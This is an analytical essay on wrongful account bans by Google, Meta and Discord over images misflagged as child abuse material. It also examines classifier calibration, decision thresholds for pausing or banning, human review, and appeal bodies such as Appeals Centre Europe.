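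Cassio, a father in Houston, had nearly the same experience one day later. At a paediatrician's request, he photographed his son's genital infection with an Android phone, which backed up the pictures to Google Photos. He then sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to use a new email address. That autumn, a Houston detective called him in and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google still refused to restore his decade-old account.

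Neither father got his account back, but one recovered some of the data Google had given to the police, according to an update from the reporter, Kashmir Hill, in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

Google says it consults paediatricians to help its reviewers recognise medical pictures, but Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, told the newspaper that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's pictures. Mark had been worried about swelling, and a doctor had found the same pictures useful for a diagnosis. So the pictures contained some medical evidence, and reviewers with specialist guidance either missed it or thought it insufficient. Google stood by its decisions even after the police had cleared both men.

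EFF notes that Google accused the two men within a day of each other, which may be a coincidence or point to a fault in the software or review process then. If there was a fault, these cases may not be typical of Google's system. The errors also entered child protection statistics. NCMEC reported that it had alerted authorities to "over 4,260 potential new child victims" in 2021, and the two boys were among them.

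### What captions, recipients, albums and account histories could add

Context that suggests an image is acceptable is useful only if it appears more often with acceptable images than with forbidden ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has set aside some nude pictures for a closer look, with one health guide for every 200 pictures that break the rule. If 60% of the health guides mention cancer but only 1% of the forbidden pictures do, about 23% of the pictures that mention cancer are health guides. If people who post forbidden pictures learn to add the word and 20% of their pictures mention cancer, that share falls to about 1.5%. The word is then almost useless as a signal, even though health charities still use it honestly. Meta describes this problem.

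Captions are the easiest signal to use and to fake. Reading the caption on a public post doesn't invade the user's privacy, because the user has already published it. In a private chat, the text around an image is the family's conversation, so reading it does invade their privacy. Automatically backed-up photos usually have no caption, so this signal would not have helped Mark.

The recipient seems more informative, since a picture sent to a clinic is more likely to be medical, but neither father sent the flagged pictures to a clinic through Google. Mark's wife texted them to herself, and Cassio sent them to his wife. Someone could also name an account to sound like a clinic. A list of verified clinics would prevent that, but then Google would know which users were corresponding with which doctors.

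Even a genuine recipient isn't always safe. Google gives the example of a medical professional who abused patients. *Social media images of children put on dark web by their relative* (Murphy, 2026) describes an Irish case in which a relative took photographs from a mother's private Facebook account and put them on the dark web. He had access because he was in her network of friends.

Album and folder names can reveal something about a picture without anyone opening it. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, trained a neural network to detect abuse material from file paths alone. A file path is not itself a record of a crime, so researchers can work with it without the legal restrictions that apply to the images. The network still performed well when the researchers altered the paths as an offender might.

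But that result concerns paths that suggest abuse, and clearing a parent would require one that suggests innocence. Anyone can name an album "rash for doctor", and a parent who takes a quick picture probably won't name one at all. File paths may also contain children's names, places and illnesses, so using them protects privacy less than it seems to.

Account history could show that a flagged picture is one of thousands of ordinary family photographs. In the Facebook study that EFF cites, Meta estimated that most of the reported users had no malicious intent (*Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it*). This suggests that looking beyond the image can change how a company sees the user. But Meta inferred these intentions and warns that the findings are not a precise measure.

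An ordinary account history doesn't prove innocence, because someone who abuses a child may also have thousands of ordinary family photographs. An offender can build up a harmless history or take over someone else's account. New users have no history. For a private photo library, checking the history means looking through the user's other photos.

### Searching the whole library

EFF objects that Google's staff looked through Mark's entire collection of family photographs after the flag. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, told the New York Times that a family album should be a "private sphere". Google replied that it scans only when a user takes an "affirmative action", but this includes automatic photo backups from a phone.

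The argument for looking further is that more context protects innocent people, and the police investigations support it. The Houston detective cleared Cassio after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. San Francisco police had access to everything Google held on Mark and found no crime.

Google's own search, which might have cleared Mark, gave the company a second reason to keep his account closed. It turned up a video from six months earlier of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer watch it, but guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning after they woke up.

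One explanation is that the searches had different aims. Google was looking for other exploitative material, which can add accusations but isn't designed to find an innocent explanation. A large library also offers many chances for a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly objected to one innocent picture in 10,000, and errors were independent, a search of 10,000 innocent pictures would produce at least one false accusation 63% of the time. At one error in 100,000, the chance would still be almost 10%.

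Searching for innocent explanations would be fairer but still intrusive. In the earlier example, only 900 of the service's 101,000 flags were right, so reading the messages around every flagged picture could expose about 100,000 innocent users and the people they write to. Giving the messages to the classifier before it decides would expose everybody.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a narrower approach in *How do we ensure data minimisation in our content moderation?* It advises services to use the content alone when that is enough for an accurate decision. If it isn't, a moderator can apply to see specific further information, such as earlier posts in the same thread, and the service logs the access. This is much less intrusive than opening a whole library, but the moderator still has to know where to look.

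Mark and his wife could have quickly explained the nurse's request, but Google may have had no record of it, so even a complete search might have missed the most useful evidence.

### Asking the user

Users can supply facts that no search of their accounts would find, and they are willing to do so. After the Oversight Board recommended it, Meta let people who appealed against hate speech removals explain what they had meant by the post. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten users used the option. Of those users, a fifth chose "to raise awareness" and a third chose "it was a joke". The Board doesn't report how many of these explanations were true or how many changed the outcome.

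A doctor's letter or a police report is harder to fake than a ticked box, and with the parent's permission a company could ask the clinic to confirm the letter. The parent would choose what to disclose, which is an advantage over a search. But the choice is still a poor one if parents must either hand over a child's medical details or lose their email account.

Asking the account holder about an image before reporting it could prevent a needless police inquiry, but it could also prompt an abuser to delete evidence or pressure a child. Asking afterwards avoids that risk, but by then the police may already have the parent's data. A company can at least leave the account intact while it waits for an answer.

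A true explanation may also make no difference under the rule. In 2023, a seven-year-old in Australia filmed his own bottom on a classmate's dare and uploaded the video to YouTube through the Google account of his mother, Jennifer Watkins. She explained this in her appeal, but according to the NZ Herald, Google's agents replied that the video broke the rules even if a child had acted without understanding what he was doing. Google restored the account a day after a New York Times reporter asked about it, and said it understood that the upload was not malicious.

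Google could have believed Watkins and still removed the video. Dave Willner, a Stanford fellow who has worked in trust and safety at several technology companies, points out that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. This is a good reason to remove a naked child's picture from a public site, a weaker reason to delete a private backup, and no reason to take away the mother's email.

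### What a better model could remove

A better model should avoid errors like the one on the Brazilian post. The picture itself showed the post's purpose, which the rule allowed, so the model only had to read the text and check that it matched the photographs. Some errors would remain because people can make forbidden pictures look like health guides, but ignoring eight labelled symptoms is avoidable. A better model could also correctly classify captioned posts like some of those from 2024 if the platform gave it the captions.

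A better model helps with historic photographs only after the platform decides to allow them. It could then recognise far more of them than anyone could list by hand, but it could not predict that a new photograph will become historic.

The fathers' photographs are the hardest case. A model with good medical knowledge might have noticed the swelling that Google's reviewers apparently overlooked, which could have lowered the score. But a child with an infection can also be a victim of abuse, so even a correct diagnosis would not have established why someone took the picture. To determine that, the model would have needed the nurse's request or the family's account of it.

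A good model could detect that this information is missing and identify what would settle the matter, such as a record of the appointment. The company would still have to decide whether to ask the parent for it before closing the account.

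## What a wrongful flag costs and whether review and appeal repair it

Mark explained his son's infection to Google only after the company had disabled his account, and the explanation made no difference. If Google had asked him first, the wrong flag might have led only to an awkward exchange of messages.

### From lost reach to a police inquiry

The mildest penalty is demotion, where the platform leaves a picture up but shows it to fewer people. Appeals Centre Europe has accepted complaints about demoted posts and warning screens since March 2026, but users can complain only about a restriction they have noticed.

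Removal is easier to notice. In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained to the Centre that Facebook had removed a picture, although both nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. An artist can therefore alter a picture before posting it, as Bec Wood does, and still have it taken down for three months.

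Losing a whole account is much worse. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, users with a disabled account can't sign in to any Google service or use "Sign in with Google" on other companies' sites. After a child abuse violation, Google may also refuse to let them download their data. Someone can therefore lose their email, their photographs and access to unrelated businesses because of one picture.

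People who work online also lose income when they are banned. An accusation of child abuse causes fear and shame even if nobody else hears of it, and a report to the police leads to an investigation that the company can't stop. The police can't undo the ban either. When Mark asked the investigator who cleared him to tell Google he was innocent, the officer replied, "You have to talk to Google," according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Tags Dad as Criminal After Son’s Medical Pics Sent to Doctor*.

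### Wrongful bans at Meta

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that one night in March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged both accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. The case shows what a ban can do to a small business, but it is not evidence of errors on images, because an NSFW classifier doesn't look for fraud.

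Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then disabled them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier labelled the images correctly and Meta was wrong only about who was responsible. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

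In September 2026, Meta shut down Toronto woman Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. The cause is unknown. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule the Facebook account had broken, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC. Ault compared the loss of her memories to a house fire.

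The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* reports that Meta wrongly suspended thousands of accounts for alleged child exploitation in 2025. Image classifiers are a more plausible cause of some of these bans, but the source, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, doesn't establish whether a picture, a message or something else triggered each one. Meta admitted some errors but denied that the problem was widespread.

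Claims of bias are also hard to test when a platform doesn't explain its bans. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Meta's poorly explained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse the company of censorship. A classifier that flags certain pictures too readily could produce this pattern, but so could a biased rule or a campaign of malicious complaints. Outsiders can't tell which cause is responsible unless Meta identifies the post it acted on and the rule it applied.

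### Closed accounts at Google

Some recent complaints about Google resemble the cases of the two fathers more closely. In 2026 the technology site PiunikaWeb collected posts by Reddit users who said that Google had disabled their accounts over family pictures, and estimated that there were dozens of such accounts. One user, a freelancer, had backed up 6,000 photographs of a niece and nephews to a secondary account. The ban also cut off access to two sites for finding work, a payment service, web hosting and home security cameras.

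Google restored that account within 24 hours of a second appeal. The freelancer had asked for a review by a human specialist and pointed to evidence that Google could check, such as videos from the day the niece was born. The reversal is decent evidence that Google had made a mistake, but doesn't show which picture caused it.

Another user had synced old WhatsApp files, including baptism and swimming pool pictures from 15 years earlier. Google temporarily disabled the account, removed files without identifying them, and rejected an appeal in ten minutes. The user blamed the family pictures, but WhatsApp folders also hold pictures sent by other people. The flag could have come from a context error, a hash error or an illegal image.

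Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, an independent developer, over images that really were illegal. Russo was building an app to detect NSFW images on a user's own device. To test it, he unpacked the NudeNet dataset, which several academic papers cite, into his Google Drive, not knowing that it contained CSAM. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal from an academic file-sharing site, but he remained locked out for months.

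Russo's purpose was innocent, but the flag was not a false positive, because no purpose makes such images acceptable under Google's rule. Better detection would also have flagged them. Google could have deleted the files and left his email account active.

For other offences, Google does limit the penalty to the service the user misused. In November 2026, a developer's post about losing his Google account while trying to use Antigravity, the company's AI coding tool, spread widely. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed its anti-hijacking systems and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". Google added that people who misuse Antigravity or its Gemini models lose only that service, after a warning. Its child safety policy also allows it to warn users or restrict single products, but the fathers and Russo lost their whole accounts.

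### Discord's bug

Discord has given a fuller explanation than Meta or Google of how harmless images led to bans. Its similarity matching produces false positives, so staff are supposed to review every flag while the system only pauses the user's uploads.

From May 2026, a bug turned those pauses into bans and kept the bans in place after staff had cleared the accounts. Discord said in a statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, that the bug affected around 8,200 accounts up to early July and 200 more over one weekend.

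Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only the weekend's 200 bans, about 2% of the total, to grid-like images such as the chessboards and Minecraft inventories that made the story famous. He said the rest were over "other benign images", which could include anything from spreadsheets to family photographs. Dellinger reports that one user complained of a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) over a Minecraft screenshot, so at least some people may have faced one of the most serious accusations a platform can make.

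The ban rate that weekend may not have been unusually high. If the earlier bans began on 1 May, they averaged more than 120 a day, compared with about 100 a day that weekend. The change was probably that users could see a pattern in the pictures and publicise it.

The bug also accidentally revealed how many people a matching system wrongly flagged before review, a figure companies rarely publish. The known cases amount to about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but the true number could be higher because the bug may not have affected every flagged account. Calculating a false positive rate would also require knowing how many images the system examined.

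By a rough calculation, the procedure greatly increased the damage. If reviewers normally cleared a flag within a day, the 8,200 users would have lost about 8,200 days of uploading in total. Assuming the bans were spread evenly from May to early July, the average one lasted about a month, so the users lost some 270,000 days of account access.

Reviewers correctly cleared the accounts, but the bug kept them banned. Routinely comparing the accounts staff had cleared with those still banned would have exposed the bug, and Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner. Discord says it has now unbanned everyone affected, though Windows Central reports that a community note on the company's X post disputes this.

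### When a flag justifies action

A simple rule from decision theory explains why a flag can be good enough for a pause but not for a ban. Let *p* be the probability that an image breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of acting wrongly against an innocent user, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

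(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the company should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing an innocent person's uploads for a day does 1 unit of harm, and letting an abuser upload for that day does 99. To minimise expected harm, the company would pause uploads when the probability that a user is an abuser exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. At that threshold, it pauses 99 innocent users for every abuser, which is still justified under this rule because each pause does so little harm.

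Suppose a wrongful ban with a police report does 1,000 units of harm. The threshold then depends on how much harm follows if the company does nothing about a real abuser.

| Cost of doing nothing about real abuse | Probability needed for a ban and report |
|---:|---:|
| 250 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 1% |

Someone who rates the harm of missed abuse at 99,000 units would therefore accept a ban and a police report on a 1% chance of abuse. Most people would find that outrageous, including many who agree that abuse is 99 times worse than a wrongful report.

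Instead of banning a user immediately or doing nothing, a company can usually pause uploads, have someone review the image, and then decide. Compared with that, an immediate ban only prevents the harm that a day's delay would cause while uploads are paused. If that harm is 10 units and a wrongful ban and report causes 1,000, an immediate ban and report is justified only when the probability that the flag is correct is above 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99%. The threshold is lower if the image suggests that a child is in imminent danger, because even an hour's delay could be terrible.

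Discord's intended procedure fits this reasoning. In this example, a match with a 2% chance of being right would pass the 1% threshold for a pause. When the bug turned pauses into bans, the system in effect applied the threshold for a pause to a much harsher penalty.

### The price of missed abuse

The rule is only as reliable as the values it assigns to each kind of error, and C_FN, the value for a missed image, is very hard to set. This is because a missed image may be another copy of one that police identified years ago, or it may be the only sign that someone is abusing a child now. NCMEC escalated only about one in 400 of its 2025 reports as urgent, and those cases would be obscured in an average over all reports.

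Missing the first evidence of ongoing abuse does the most harm, and that image can look just like the rash photograph. A company can't set a high threshold for private family pictures and a low one for dangerous cases, because it doesn't yet know which is which.

A classifier that misses one of an abuser's images may still catch another, which can make a single miss less harmful. If an abuser uploads ten new images and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it misses all ten only about once in a thousand times. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a classifier that misses one image may miss similar ones for the same reason. A victim may also appear in only one image.

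Wrongful reports can also hurt children other than the one in the picture. A detective who spends a day clearing a father has one less day to look for a child in danger, so C_FP includes the abuse that goes undetected as a result.

Some people will reject the calculation altogether, because adding up harms and benefits allows a large benefit to one child to outweigh serious harm to many parents, who never agreed to that exchange. EFF objects to scanning partly on these grounds. But a company that scans has to set a threshold, and any threshold implicitly weighs one kind of error against the other. The company may weigh them differently than society would, since a missed abuser can bring lawsuits and terrible publicity, while wrongly banning a user of a free service does the company very little harm.

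### Why scores must be calibrated

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the images that score 0.9 break the content policy. A company can check this by having reviewers judge a sample of images from each range of scores.

Calibration on a test set doesn't automatically carry over to real uploads. Suppose that half the images in the test set break the rule and that a score of 0.99 is correctly calibrated there. The odds that such an image breaks the rule are 99 to 1. On a service where only one image in 1,000 breaks the rule, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives

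99 × 1/999 ≈ 0.1,

which is a probability of about 9%. At one image in 100,000, it would be about 0.1%. This assumes that acceptable and forbidden images each look much the same in the test set as on the service. A company that took the 0.99 literally would ban people on evidence that, in the earlier example, justifies a pause in the first case and no action at all in the second.

A score can also be calibrated overall and badly wrong for one group. If 1,000 images score 0.9 and 900 of them break the rule, the score is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 40 of the 100 acceptable images are photographs that parents took for doctors. Anyone who knew this would put the probability that those 40 break the rule close to zero. More samples of the same images won't fix this. The company needs either the missing context or a procedure that lets parents supply it.

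### Review before action

Google has people review new images before it acts, which removes many errors because a person can see at once that a chessboard is harmless. It is unclear whether review removes enough of them.

In the earlier example of 100 million images, the cruder classifier produced about 900 correct flags and 100,000 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones. They would confirm flags on 855 abusive images and about 1,000 innocent ones. More than half the people the company then banned and reported would be innocent.

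A second reviewer who also erred 1% of the time, independently of the first, would cut the wrongful confirmations to about ten. But two people who see the same close-up without the nurse's request will tend to make the same mistake, so the real improvement could be much smaller for context errors. Giving the second reviewer different information might help more than having another person look at the same picture.

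Review itself does harm, because strangers look at intimate family photographs that the software wrongly flagged. This harm is much smaller than that of a wrongful report, and a more accurate classifier would reduce it by sending fewer pictures to reviewers.

### Appeals to the company

In the second of Google's two appeals, users can send more information for a Google reviewer to evaluate. The chance to add information is the most valuable part of the appeals for a context error, and it may be what saved the freelancer's account.

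Users who appeal to Google also give up more privacy, because they agree to let the company examine their account data to find out what happened. A parent who objects to the first search has to accept another one or lose the account.

A picture wrongly confirmed as abuse might also affect later decisions about other people. Google keeps the CSAM it reports for as long as the law requires or as long as it needs it to improve its detection technology, whichever is longer. It removes the account identifier from the copies it keeps for that second purpose. If a reviewer mistook a medical photograph for abuse, the photograph could become a training example. Google's help page describes no procedure for removing such pictures after police have cleared the parent.

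Meta has gone further in automating its appeals. Software may be able to check a simple case in seconds, so a fast decision isn't necessarily unfair. But when a system closes a case within minutes without naming the rule, the user has no chance to correct the company's assumption about a picture.

Until now, Meta's complaint forms have been poorly suited to correcting errors of context. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. Meta has since promised a text box and the option to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026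 that these commitments were legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out.

A user could then attach a doctor's letter or explain that a photograph demonstrates a breast examination. It is less certain that anyone would read it. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to disclose who will check the evidence and how much of the work software will do, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that her organisation has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, more than 360 of them in EU countries. People chose to send in these reports, so they don't give a rate of wrongful bans.

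The Commission has no other open proceedings about Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures. It told netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings.

An appeal system also has to guard against fraud. Hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot in May 2026 to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. A company that restores accounts too readily may hand some of them to thieves, so Meta had some reason to be careful with the identity documents Rodney needed it to accept. This risk is a good reason to have trained staff check disputed evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing to look at the evidence.

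### Outside bodies and public pressure

Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. It can therefore correct a misapplied exception for medical nudity, but it can't add that exception to a policy that lacks it.

The Centre received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts up to March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but it decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the content. In most other cases, the platforms failed to supply the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. Some said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. The table shows what happened between April 2025 and March 2026 when the Centre did see the content.

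| Type of decision | Cases reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook suspensions | 56 | 45% |
| Instagram suspensions | 20 | 30% |
| TikTok suspensions | 56 | 25% |
| Removals for adult nudity or sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Removals for violent or graphic content | 14 | 43% |

The nudity figure is the most relevant to images, and it suggests that users who reach this stage have a good chance of success. But it covers only 229 disputes in a year, whereas Instagram alone removed 1.7 million items under its nudity rule in the European Union in six months. The suspension figures are much less certain. Even if the 20 Instagram cases were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. They probably weren't random, because the cases the Centre could review depended on the platforms' ability or willingness to supply the content.

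The Centre also made 2,907 rulings on content that year, and 7,378 default rulings for users because platforms had sent nothing. It overruled the platforms in 59% of the cases it reviewed, or 88% if the defaults are counted. A default ruling shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but it provides no evidence about whether the picture was innocent.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a newer and higher rate of 74% for reviewed cases from October 2025 to September 2026, when the Centre received 43,000 disputes. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes, and many complaints concern harmful posts that a platform left up, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that platforms became worse at judging pictures. Google remained particularly unhelpful, sending only two of the more than 850 pieces of content that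 the Centre requested.

Even a user who wins may get nothing, because the rulings don't bind the platforms, and the Centre often can't find out whether a platform complied. The Centre couldn't have helped the two fathers anyway. It covers social media services rather than private photo backups, and it doesn't accept disputes about CSAM, so the people facing the gravest accusation can't use it.

Meta's Oversight Board can look more deeply at how the company reaches its decisions, but it takes few cases. Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) quotes the Board as saying that the ban in question raised "serious questions". The Board has since taken up another case, announced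 on 2 December in its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). It concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture. The case has little to do with medical nudity, but a ruling on notice or appeals could help people banned for other reasons.

In several cases, publicity worked better than any formal remedy. Rodney got a remedy only after the New York Times became involved, and Google admitted its error in the Antigravity user's case after his post had spread widely. Google restored Jennifer Watkins's account a day after a reporter asked about it. When the reporter asked how other people could challenge a rejected appeal, other than by emailing the newspaper, Google had no answer, according to the NZ Herald. But publicity is an especially poor remedy for parents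 wrongly accused of child abuse, because many won't want their names connected with the accusation.

### What reversal rates cannot show

Companies and regulators often judge appeal systems by the share of appeals that succeed. For someone who has lost an account, a more useful number is the share of wrongful bans that the company eventually reverses. A company can have a higher appeal success rate than another and still reverse a smaller share of its wrongful bans. For example, two companies might each ban 9,000 users rightly and 1,000 wrongly, and never restore a guilty user on appeal.

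| | Difficult appeals | Easy appeals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 100 | 800 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 50 | 3,200 |
| Wrongly banned users restored | 90 | 600 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 60% | 15% |
| Share of wrongful bans repaired | 9% | 60% |

The first company leaves 910 innocent people without their accounts and the second leaves 400, even though the first looks more willing to admit mistakes. A low success rate could also mean that reviewers reject every appeal, so the rate alone doesn't show whether an appeal system is careful or useless.

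Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions in the European Union, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. The total shows that complaints can get content and accounts restored on a large scale. The headline calls the reversed decisions "abusive", which goes too far because not every reversal corrects an error.

Counting reversals can make unstable moderation look successful. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later for copyright, and then restored it again, which counts as two reversals for one person.

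To measure how often wrongful bans are repaired, a company could draw a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and ask the users for their side before judging each case again. It could then publish the share of wrongful bans it had reversed and how long each had lasted. The length of a ban matters because a business that gets its account back after two months may already have lost its customers, yet in the statistics that reversal counts the same as one made within an hour. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision in the year to March 2026, though it has since cut that by about two weeks.
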